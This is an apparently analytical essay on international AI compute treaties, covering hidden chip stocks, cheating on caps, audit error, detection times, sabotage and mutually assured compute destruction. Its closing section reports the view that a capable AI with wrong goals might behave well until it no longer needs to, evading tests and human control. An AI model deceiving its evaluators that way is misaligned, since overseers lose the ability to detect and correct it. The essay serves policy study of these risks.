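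A state gains less from secrecy when the rest of the world shares more research. If everyone else together makes ten units a year and shares them, the same state gains at most 11.33, or 13 percent more than they do. These figures are also upper limits because the state has to spend time and chips putting other people's ideas into practice.

A small hidden project depends on this borrowing. With 1 percent of one state's chips, it would make about 0.04 units a year alone. If it can read what a single open rival discovers, it makes up to 1.04 units, so its methods stay current and may get two weeks ahead over a year. But it still has only 1 percent of the chips to use them on. If the treaty stops open research, or if rivals keep their methods secret, the project loses most of this help. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

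Secrecy also puts the project at a disadvantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training their models directly on feedback from users. A hidden project has no customers, so this advantage would go to its law-abiding rivals.

### When progress speeds up

These lags date from a time when humans still did much of the research. At the three-month doubling time that Davidson and Houlden assume, a follower three months behind has software half as good as the leader's. With their eightfold speed-up from full automation, software doubles eight times in those three months, so the leader's is 256 times as good as the follower's.

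Whether the lag would stay at three months depends on which steps of copying take the most time. AI could help a follower read papers, rewrite code and test borrowed ideas, and if all of copying became eight times faster, the lag would shrink to 11 days. But finding out that the leader has something new, and getting access to it or stealing it, might not become much faster. A follower whose own AI couldn't yet do research would be at the greatest disadvantage, because its copying would stay slow while the leader sped up.

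So far, faster progress hasn't lengthened the lag. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over one year, and the lags measured by Raschka and AISI held steady or shrank over the same year. But a doubling is a much milder test than an eightfold speed-up.

A few months can make a large difference when an ability improves suddenly, as cyber skills did. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government evaluation, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability that spring, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, AISI had found K3.1 Pro level with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

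### Whether self-improvement entrenches a leader

Rhodium Group treats this as an open question. It describes self-improvement as a spectrum that ends with models building their successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of export controls think America has a limited time to use its compute lead before AI reaches that point. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as one more step in ordinary AI development, and argue that tighter controls would only push China to become self-reliant sooner.

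Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, and that finding them takes compute too. As models do more of the research, a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but only if it stops distillation and cuts off China's access to American chips. In Anthropic's other scenario, the United States does neither and China stays a few months behind, much as it is now. On Anthropic's account, a leader's advantage compounds only if followers can't get access to its models or to chips like its own. Anthropic would benefit commercially if competitors could no longer distil its models.

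A lead of that size is plausible if copying stops. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. That advantage alone would give a lead of seven months at G = 50 and nearly twelve at G = 12. The rest would have to come from faster research. If the lag is now six to nine months and grew by four or five months a year, as in the calculation without copying, it would reach roughly 14 to 19 months after two years.

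A cheating state with 1.5 times its rivals' compute has a much smaller advantage to compound. Parrack's figures imply that its research would be about 1.23 times as fast as theirs. With compute frozen and no copying, its lead would grow by just under three months each year.

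## Hidden projects in proposed treaties

*Plan A* and MIRI's draft agreement both focus on secret programmes. Both accept that AI-automated research can compound, but they disagree about how many hidden chips that would take. *Plan A* estimates that a hidden project with half a million H100-equivalents would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. MIRI's researchers want inspectors to monitor any set of more than 16. Much of the disagreement comes from how much compute each treaty leaves to everyone else.

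### How much a state could hide

In *Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The two countries inspect each other's data centres and together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Companies keep adding chips and publish all their AI research. The blog Planned Obsolescence calls the deal arms control at the most basic level, because it lets each country take its time without fearing that the other will race ahead.

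The authors assume that China might prepare to cheat. They estimate that a competent effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could leave China with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) when the deal starts, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that inspectors find the project. One branch of the scenario follows a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so the project has one chip for every 200 that legal developers use for research.

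Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, uses a larger hidden share. In his account, the two governments trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and China hides the other 1.5 percent, slightly above the top of the authors' interval. He reports their conclusion that even a hidden project of this size would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion.

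Half a million hidden chips is plausible, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But a stock of that size is hard to conceal. At 700 watts each, 500,000 H100s draw 350 megawatts before cooling, and they think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are less confident about cases where a state deliberately undermines the count of its own chips.

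### Why the project would be so slow

One reader of the scenario worked out that the hidden project builds AI better than the top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. When the pause takes full effect in early 2030, unrestricted developers would have been about a year from superintelligence. The hidden project therefore needs about fourteen years to do what they would have done in one, even though it can read everyone else's research. When the reader asked why, the authors' short answer was that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it.

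In their longer answer, they model what happens to a project that loses nine-tenths of its research compute. In a list of open questions about *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen writes that the team's best guess is that the intelligence explosion goes 6 times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

The model measures a project's capability by the effective compute it has accumulated, E. Each year E grows by T × S, where T is the training compute the project uses that year and S is the efficiency of its software. A tenfold cut in compute cuts T tenfold, so progress at first slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, because in the long run capability grows only as fast as software improves, and software progress slows by less than tenfold. The project keeps the AI models it has already trained and can still use them for research.

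The smaller project has another handicap. To reach a given capability with fewer chips, it needs better software than the larger project had at that point, and by then it has used up more of the easy ideas. If it has a tenth of the training compute and progresses N times more slowly, its software has to be 10/N times as good. Let k be the factor by which the loss of experiments and AI researchers directly reduces research effort, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

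N = k × (10 / N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = (k × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

If research effort falls fivefold and β is 0.25, Davidson and Houlden's central value, progress slows by a factor of 5.7. The slowdown would be fivefold if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0) and would approach tenfold if they got harder extremely quickly.

A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute means that speed is proportional to compute to the power of 0.78, close to the 0.7 used in the two-project calculations. The table extends the team's estimate to smaller projects.

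| Hidden project's compute compared with the leader's | Slowdown, low estimate | Slowdown, central estimate | Slowdown, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 1/13 | 4 times | 7.5 times | 10 times |
| 1/40 | 7 times | 18 times | 28 times |
| 1/200 | 18 times | 62 times | 120 times |

The last row compares 500,000 chips with all legal research compute, but in an unrestricted race no single company would have all of it. If the largest company has a fifth, or 20 million H100-equivalents, the hidden project has a fortieth as much compute and needs about 18 years to do what that company does in one. This is roughly consistent with the scenario's figure of 14 years.

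With 1.5 million chips, the authors' median estimate before accounting for detection, the project has about a thirteenth of the leader's compute and needs only seven and a half years, so it would finish before the scenario's pause ends in 2040. The conclusion that a hidden project needs more than a decade therefore depends on inspectors finding or deterring much of what a state could hide. At the low end of the estimated slowdown, even 500,000 chips are enough to finish in seven years. Larsen writes that many team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

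The model's assumption that a project can always keep training its existing AI system is too favorable to the hidden project. If a new design required starting from scratch, the hidden project would have to accumulate all its effective compute again at its low rate.

### Growth by chips instead of algorithms

*Plan A* has legal developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, and it limits the use of new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

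Suppose the legal developers kept the chips they had, made their software 200 times more efficient, and let every method leak. A hidden project with one chip for every 200 of theirs could then do whatever they could do at the start. This would take a little over two years if algorithms improved tenfold a year, and nearly five if they improved threefold. If the legal developers instead got 200 times as many chips and used the old algorithms, the hidden project would be no closer to matching what they could do at the start.

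*Plan A* would make all AI research public so that each country can see what the others are doing. It accepts that new model designs and better training procedures will spread, but expects less leakage of large libraries of practice environments, chip-specific software, and methods that work only at large scale. A hidden project would gain little from these large-scale methods, which could be important because most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed depended on scale.

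Some readers think this underestimates the danger of open research. *Plan A* mostly regulates the use of giant clusters, but someone might publish a learning method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human brain uses 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. That is about 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, 500,000 H100s would have enough computing power to match thirty years of human learning in about half an hour. Legal developers' advantage of hundreds of times more chips would then be little comfort.

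The project might also acquire a finished model. Larsen lists as open questions whether governments can tell early on if they can prevent the theft of model weights, and how much capability a project could gain by distillation. In the scenario, legal companies have AI at the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s. A hidden project that stole such a model could use copies of it as expert AI researchers without having trained the model itself, though it would still be short of chips for experiments.

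The authors warn that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding or research. Their proposed deal starts about a year before companies would have built an Automated Coder, and they think an earlier start would be better still. The table gives the slowdown as a multiple of the time the remaining work would take without restrictions. If only three months of unrestricted work remained when the pause began, a project slowed by a factor of 18 would need about four and a half years instead of 18 years.

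The hidden project also limits how long the treaty can hold AI capabilities at one level. From the mid-2030s, legal developers stop at the top human level while they work on making stronger AI safe. A hidden project would keep going, so it would gain on the legal developers however many chips they had. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason for finishing the safety work within a decade or two. The authors expect that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and better ways of checking what chips are doing will have ruled out a hidden project. Without those technologies, they are less sure, but they still think inspectors would very likely find one of this size.

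### Legal chips that a state could redirect

Davidson worries about "dry tinder", the chips that legal companies would accumulate while the deal holds. By Forethought's calculation, legal compute in *Plan A* grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden stock of 500,000 chips would therefore shrink from 0.25 percent of the total to less than a millionth. But if the deal collapsed, all the legal chips would become available for an intelligence explosion.

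He uses the authors' own rule of thumb, in a version where ten times the compute makes the explosion about 5 times faster. The explosion would go 25 times faster in 2033 than if the deal had never existed, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also be able to start one, because *Plan A* helps them catch up.

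The accumulated chips could allow an explosion that a shortage of compute would have prevented. If the need to run experiments limits the speed of research, more chips raise that limit. So someone who thinks a compute shortage makes an explosion unlikely today should worry more about *Plan A*'s growing stock of chips than someone who expects an explosion anyway.

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite plan, in which governments stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. A state that openly broke this treaty would have far fewer chips to redirect, but a hidden project would benefit from every method that leaked. To reduce leakage, he suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that need a lot of compute, and tailoring the best software to the legal projects' hardware so that it runs badly on anything else. He also argues that governments could easily switch from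 his plan to *Plan A* by adding chips, whereas switching the other way would mean destroying chips that people had come to depend on. He is not sure which plan is safer overall. A major drawback of his own is that larger models with readable reasoning are probably easier to make safe than smaller models with more opaque methods.

A modest overrun would matter little in *Plan A* as long as the inspections worked. The scenario already gives the United States a legal advantage of 1.75 to 1 over China in 2040, with 35 percent of compute to China's 20. Controls on what the chips do hold research back. If those controls failed, a state could gain more by redirecting its chips to research than by acquiring 50 percent more chips. At the start of 2029, about half of AI compute is used for something other than research, so moving all of it to research would immediately double a typical state's research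 compute.

### A hidden stock when legal compute is small

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and further training of models that predate it to 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and may use only methods on an approved list. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors can visit. The agreement also bans research that would lead to more capable general AI.

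Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth tracking down even if new ones soon outnumber them, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just from their share of the total. *Plan A* relies heavily on the share. The table compares what the same hidden stock of chips amounts to under each treaty. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips do low-precision arithmetic at half their peak speed, so the chips are somewhat faster here than in the earlier examples.

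| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Compared with legal research compute in *Plan A* | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP | A 100-day run compared with MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 28 hours | 86 times |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.8 hours | 860 times |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 33 minutes | 4,300 times |
| 1,500,000 | 1.5% | 11 minutes | 13,000 times |

In *Plan A*, a hidden project with 500,000 chips competes with legal developers who have 200 times its research compute and better models. Under MIRI's agreement, the same project would probably be the largest AI developer in the world, and in 100 days it could train a model with 4,300 times as much compute as any new legal model. With the same algorithms and staff, it would make the same progress under either proposal. But under MIRI's agreement no other developer would be advancing, so all of that progress would add to its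 lead.

A *Plan A* co-author argues that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could matter more under a treaty that dismantles the chip industry than under *Plan A*, where it would gain little strategic advantage. After a decade in which everyone else had stopped, the project might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating research. The co-author doesn't think it is obvious how that situation would turn out.

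The two-project model gives a similar answer. If a full-sized stock is *Plan A*'s 100 million research chips, 500,000 chips is 0.5 percent of it. With an exponent of 0.7, a hidden project with automated research needs about 5 million chips to outpace unrestricted human researchers, but fewer than 250,000 if a treaty holds everyone else to 30 percent a year.

MIRI proposes to leave much less compute hidden. Under its timetable, authorities would find every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining clusters of more than 16 would take up to two years. A hidden project with 100 H100-equivalents would need almost four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and one with 16 would need two years.

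### What a research ban adds

These limits are useful only while algorithms stay roughly the same. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to find shrinks by two-thirds each year, until ordinary computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train with present methods. If algorithms improve 100-fold, training it takes 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in two years. At the recent pace of perhaps tenfold a year, algorithms would improve that much in two years. A research ban would have to slow progress so that the same improvement took decades.

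Nobody knows how well a ban would work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would improve by 2 to 26 percent a year, and a 100-fold gain would take 20 to 200 years. Progress might slow less, because the most productive researchers would not necessarily leave first. Scher calls his estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban.

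The ban is enforced mainly through people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview and track. He lists 28 ways to enforce or verify a ban, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects.

For legal data centres, he suggests checking the code of training runs for methods that nobody had before the ban. This check could catch a state that did its research on a small hidden cluster and then tried to use a large legal one to train the resulting model. It would not stop the state from training the model on hidden chips. The more chips a state has hidden, the less it needs the legal data centres, so the absolute size of the hidden stock matters here too.

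Secret data centres are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis, and AI that can do research would make it worse, because a violator would then need only chips rather than both chips and expert staff. A few people could run a project that once took hundreds, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. The estimated fall in research effort would also become much less useful as a guide, because the threat of prison doesn't deter AI models as it does human researchers. Scher therefore wants to stop anyone from building AI that is good at AI research, for instance by capping code at 5 percent of a model's training data.

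That would have been easier in 2025, when MIRI published its draft. AI still fails at open-ended research on its own, so a treaty signed now would not be too late by either group's standard. But existing models already help with research, and a hidden project could run one without a large training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such AI exists, a treaty has to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

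### Accounting errors in an open slowdown

Some proposals would slow known companies without banning research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies move compute from capabilities R&D to other work, such as serving customers. In one illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities R&D falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The company would log what each job does, how many chip-hours it takes and, where AI is doing the work, which model runs it. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

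Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies were under significant pressure to cheat.

An error of that size could hide the kind of breach the compounding argument concerns. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company limited to using 20 percent for capabilities R&D could be using 26 percent, or 1.3 times its limit. With an exponent of 0.7, it would do research about 20 percent faster than an honest competitor with the same chips and gain about 2.4 months of lead a year. If the error instead means 6 percent of the compute used for capabilities R&D, the company would be using only 1.06 times its limit and would gain about two weeks a year.

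On the first reading, the same error allows a larger overrun relative to the limit when the limit is stricter. If the limit were 10 percent, an error of 6 percent of total compute would let a project reach 1.6 times the limit. This is a smaller version of the problem with hidden chips under MIRI's agreement, where a fixed amount of undetected compute gives a larger advantage because the legal amount is low.

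The error is also large in absolute terms. In *Plan A*, 6 percent of the world's compute at the start of 2029 would be 12 million H100-equivalents, 24 times the hidden project's stock. A company that diverted compute within its own data centres would also have its full staff and newest models. Misreporting in known data centres could therefore be a more promising route to faster research than a secret data centre, provided that auditors can't reduce the error below 6 percent.

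### Waiting before a new model does research

A company can also slow the feedback loop by waiting before it uses each new model for its own research, as in Anthropic's 14-day trial and Amodei's proposal of 60 to 90 days. It keeps all its chips during the wait, so it can still serve customers and run experiments with older models.

Breaking the rule also takes no extra chips. A company that used its new model at once while competitors waited would have AI researchers 14, 60 or 90 days more advanced than theirs, depending on the required wait. If the gain measured in METR's pilot accumulates evenly, ignoring a 14-day wait makes researchers 7 percent more productive, which speeds up algorithmic progress by 4 percent under Greenblatt's formula. Ignoring a 60-day wait speeds it up by 17 percent, and ignoring a 90-day wait by 27 percent. Exceeding a compute cap by 50 percent speeds it up by only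 10 percent. All these figures are probably too high, since the pilot's task suited AI unusually well.

Companies would be more tempted to ignore the wait if AI took over the research. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, software efficiency then doubles about every 11 days. After a 14-day wait, a model's software would be less than half as efficient as the newest, and after 60 days it would be about 1/38 as efficient. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 for research labour, a company that ignored the wait would progress about 1.3 times as fast as competitors that waited 14 days and 3 times as fast as competitors that waited 60. These are upper limits, because the wait would itself slow the doublings.

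Larsen and Dean suggest using their compute accounts to check such waits. The logs would show which model a company used for internal work and when, so an auditor could see whether the company had started using a new model for capabilities research too soon. With reports every two weeks, however, a company could break a 14-day wait, and the wait could be over before the next report came out.

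## What a lead is worth before others respond

A state that exceeds a cap gets better software than its rivals for a while. This lead helps only if the state can turn the software into military, economic or political power before its rivals notice and respond.

### Whether months are enough

The most demanding standard for a lead is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whether an actor has one depends on what it could do to everyone else, so no particular gap in software is enough by itself. Katja Grace points out that even an AI more capable than all of humanity might not have this advantage, because its copies could be working for many different owners. That reason would not apply to a secret state project, where all the copies would have the same owner.

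In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap. A 50 percent overrun with compute frozen gives a nine-week lead, which would equal less than two years of military progress at the normal pace.

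Aschenbrenner also thinks a few months could plausibly be enough, but for a different reason. In a fast intelligence explosion, the leader might have substantially superhuman AI while its rivals' AI was still at roughly human level. The leader could then attack by hacking, or with a limited number of drones, before rebuilding its armed forces. His remark that every month of lead will matter is about safety, since a country that is comfortably ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

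Most of the weapons he describes have to be made in factories. He imagines defeating a nuclear deterrent with millions of tiny drones that find and disable an enemy's missiles, or with thousands of interceptors for each missile launched. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that defends the deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also says a monopoly on power would probably require overcoming nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar". Sytsma notes that a country can close a gap in AI capability without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. Likewise, a state that pulls ahead in AI capability doesn't automatically gain more power stations or shipyards.

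The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but did not take over the world. In Grace's reading group, one commenter argued that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

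Christiano argued more generally in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and that others might seize its assets by force before then. This is a good argument against a start-up taking over the world but a much weaker one against a great power doing so, because a country with a quarter of world output would only have to triple its productivity to match everyone else combined.

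The dispute is largely about whether a state could overpower its rivals with software alone. Hacking is the best candidate, because it needs no factories and AI's cyber skills have improved suddenly before. But breaking into some networks wouldn't be enough, because the state would have to disable enough of its rivals' forces, including their nuclear weapons, that they couldn't retaliate.

The leader would also need to decide how to use its advantage. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, asks what the United States would do with a year's lead over China. It could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until China's systems arrived. He suspects governments would choose some easy stopgap.

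### Four durations

Whether a cheating state gains depends on four lengths of time:

- how long the state takes to get an advantage it can use
- how long its rivals take to detect the breach
- how long they then take to respond
- how long they need to overtake it once they drop the cap

Suppose a treaty allows two states equal compute for AI research. One secretly uses 1.5 times its allowance, which takes every AI chip it has. The other complies, but could use three times its allowance if it switched the chips serving its customers to research. The two states start with equally advanced AI and copy nothing from each other. As in the earlier two-project calculations, research speed is proportional to compute to the power of 0.7.

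The cheat does research 1.33 times as fast as its rival, so its lead grows by about a third of a month every month. Inspectors take six months to detect the breach, and the rival's government takes another two to leave the treaty and reassign its chips. By then the cheat is 2.6 months ahead. The rival now works at 2.16 times its pace under the cap, while the cheat still works at 1.33 times that pace, and the rival overtakes the cheat 3.2 months later.

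Nobody knows how large a software gap would have to be to be decisive. This example assumes that the cheat needs software 32 times as good as its rival's (five doublings) and then a month to prepare to use it. The table compares two cases. In the slow case, people still direct the research, and software quality doubles every three months at the capped pace. In the fast case, AI does all the research and everything goes eight times faster, so software quality doubles every 11 days. The example assumes no further acceleration in either case.

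| | Slow research | Fast research |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat's time to a usable advantage | 47 months | 6.7 months |
| Time until detection | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time from detection to response | 2 months | 2 months |
| Time from response to overtaking | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |
| Largest gap in software | 1.8 times | 128 times |
| When the cheat has a usable advantage | never | months 6.7 to 8.9 |

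In the slow case, the cheat gains nothing it can use, because its rival overtakes it in the twelfth month, about three years before the cheat would have been ready. In the fast case, with the same breach and the same inspectors, the cheat has a little over two months in which its software is good enough, and its rival has not yet responded for the first five or six weeks of that time.

To prevent this, the rival would have to detect the breach and respond within 5.7 months, before the gap reached 32 times. If full automation made research 32 times faster, at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the rival would have about six weeks. In the slow case, it would have nearly four years. Inspections every few months could therefore be enough for a treaty signed now but far too slow once AI does the research.

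The result depends on the assumption that preparation takes one month. If the cheat needed two years to build weapons after reaching the necessary gap, it would lose in both cases.

### Leaving the cap

In this example, the rival can overtake the cheat only because the rival has more chips in reserve. If both states had the same number of chips, they would progress equally fast after leaving the cap, and the cheat would stay 2.6 months ahead. The threat to leave a treaty is therefore worth much more to some countries than to others.

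Suppose the United States and China agree to equal caps, and China exceeds its cap by 50 percent by using all its chips. If the United States then left the cap and put its full stock of chips, about nine times China's, into research, it would erase China's 2.6-month lead in just over two weeks. China would have lost the treaty that restrained the United States and would be at a large disadvantage in the race that followed. If the United States cheated instead, China could also leave the cap, but that would not let it catch up.

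Switching chips to research is quicker than building data centres, but the chips stop serving customers, so the AI systems that businesses rely on get slower or more expensive. A government might also hesitate to end a treaty over a breach that has so far given the other side only slightly better software.

### Sanctions and sabotage

Sanctions are a milder option. Export controls would stop a cheating state from getting new chips, but it would keep the ones it had already used to cheat. Tariffs and financial penalties would raise the cost of cheating without slowing the research much. All of these need time to work, and rivals have plenty of time only in the slow case.

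Sabotage can work faster. If rivals disabled all the cheat's research chips in the example, the complying state would catch up in 2.6 months without exceeding the cap. If they disabled only half, catching up would take 14 months, because the cheat would still be working at about four-fifths of the capped pace. The cheat would also keep any models and methods it had already copied elsewhere.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their deterrence proposal on the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. The three think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

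Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could observe each other's AI projects well enough to deter them. They also worry about unclear red lines, escalation and how different AI is from nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate afterwards. But a state deterring an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, based on intelligence about what it might soon be able to do.

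These objections are especially strong for a small overrun. A state that uses 1.5 times its permitted research compute in declared data centres may look exactly like one that complies, except in what its chips are doing. Its model might be only a point or two better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a government is unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over such a small lead.

Supporters reply that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even without MAIM as a doctrine, and that the threat of sabotage could support cooperation and verification. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* adds that powerful countries should want each other to know where their advanced chips are, just as the United States wants Russia to know where its nuclear material is. I think this is a reasonable defence of using MAIM to deter an open bid for dominance. It is a weaker defence of using MAIM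 to enforce a treaty under which 50 percent breaches must be detected, because at that stage rivals could credibly threaten only covert sabotage, and they would first have to find the breach.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* sets out *Plan A*, in which the world deliberately adopts mutually assured compute destruction. Under the treaty, the United States and China each get the ability to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. If the deal collapses, both should return to roughly the compute they had before it, without years of accumulated chips to speed up the race.

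In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo describes two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's compute, and he would use both. New American chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips unless they received one from the United States. Governments might not trust these codes, so the countries could also put new data centres within each other's reach, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Troops could then seize or destroy the data centres without firing missiles at either country's home territory.

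He also wants detection to be nearly immediate. If government auditors came once a month, a company could start something forbidden as soon as they left, or disguise it as safety research. Under *Plan A*, research data centres would publish logs of their work as it happened, and rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could look for violations.

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps the United States from launching nuclear weapons at Russia. By the same logic, China wouldn't destroy American data centres after an American violation, because America would then destroy China's. *Plan A* therefore depends on countries being willing to make the kind of first strike that deterrence discourages.

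Striking could also leave China worse off in the race that followed. Under *Plan A*, each country keeps some older chips in storage that the other can't destroy. America has 80 percent of these chips and China has 8 percent. If both sides' newer data centres were destroyed in 2040, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, and America might already have copied its newest models out of the data centres. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

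Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be enormous, and he wants them to be, so that countries destroy compute only to prevent something even worse and never over a trade dispute. He expects countries to respond to less frightening violations with ordinary diplomacy, such as tariffs or exclusion from the Olympics. He concedes that a future American president might claim that superintelligence had become safe and go ahead with it, and that nobody else might dare to respond. But he argues that other countries would hold back only if they thought things would probably turn out fine, and that this would still be better than today's race.

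Davidson's answer depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his main concern is that regulators will make a mistake. It also leaves small breaches to diplomacy, which works if they stay small. But in the fast case, the cheat's software goes from about twice as good as its rival's after one month to 32 times as good after less than six. For much of that time, the breach might not seem serious enough to justify destroying the cheat's data centres. By the time it did, the cheat might be able to defend itself. Davidson worries that it could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt enemy military operations and send troops to protect its data centres. One fix he suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for people to decide.

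Others object to the arrangement itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it only half a deal because it explains how each side could destroy the other's compute but has no real procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that making valuable data centres easy to destroy could cause a crisis. Nuclear forces are stable partly because enough of them would survive an attack. A country with exposed data centres might strike or seize its rival's first, or destroy them because of a false alarm.

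### Early cheating and released rivals

A state benefits from cheating early because its advantage compounds. A lead of 2.6 months gained while people still direct the research makes its software only 1.8 times as good as its rival's, which might not alarm anyone. If the state keeps the 2.6-month lead until both sides have fully automated their research, its software will be 128 times as good. It could even return to the cap in the meantime, as long as its rival didn't catch up by copying.

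Early cheating also gives rivals more time to find the breach and remove the lead before it becomes dangerous. They could catch up by briefly exceeding the cap, stealing the cheater's methods, or demanding that the cheater stop work for 2.6 months. Rivals are worst off if they discover a long-standing breach just as AI takes over the research.

The same acceleration helps rivals who have more chips. Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years on a small stock of chips should also expect that the big legal projects could do it in a few months. By his team's central estimate, a project with a fortieth of the leader's compute is 18 times slower, so the leader could do two years of its work in about six weeks. If the leader discovered the hidden project two months before it finished, the leader could abandon the treaty within two weeks,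 start from where the hidden project began, and still finish at about the same time.

A small hidden project has to stay secret almost to the end, while a major power that modestly exceeds the cap needs secrecy only until its lead becomes usable. The number of chips a cheater's rivals could release matters as much as the number of extra chips the cheater used. If a treaty leaves a compliant country with a large reserve of chips, that country can respond strongly to cheating, though Davidson's warning about dry tinder also applies to the reserve.

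Davidson notes that a government that fears its rival might secretly start an intelligence explosion is also tempted to start one first. It may do so even if it would prefer that both sides kept to the treaty. Aschenbrenner thinks this makes arms control around superintelligence extremely unstable, because "breakout" is too easy and the reward too great. His conclusion holds best if research is fast, since slow research would give a government that suspects cheating time to wait for better evidence.

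### Losing control of the system

A cheating state also has to keep control of what it builds. The AI Futures Project does not expect people to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if the present race continues, even in companies that the public can watch. One reason, Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that a capable AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer had to, so tests could miss the problem. He adds that developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo part of the work. He thinks three months is nowhere near enough to make such a system safe, and that even a decade might not be enough if people did all the research.

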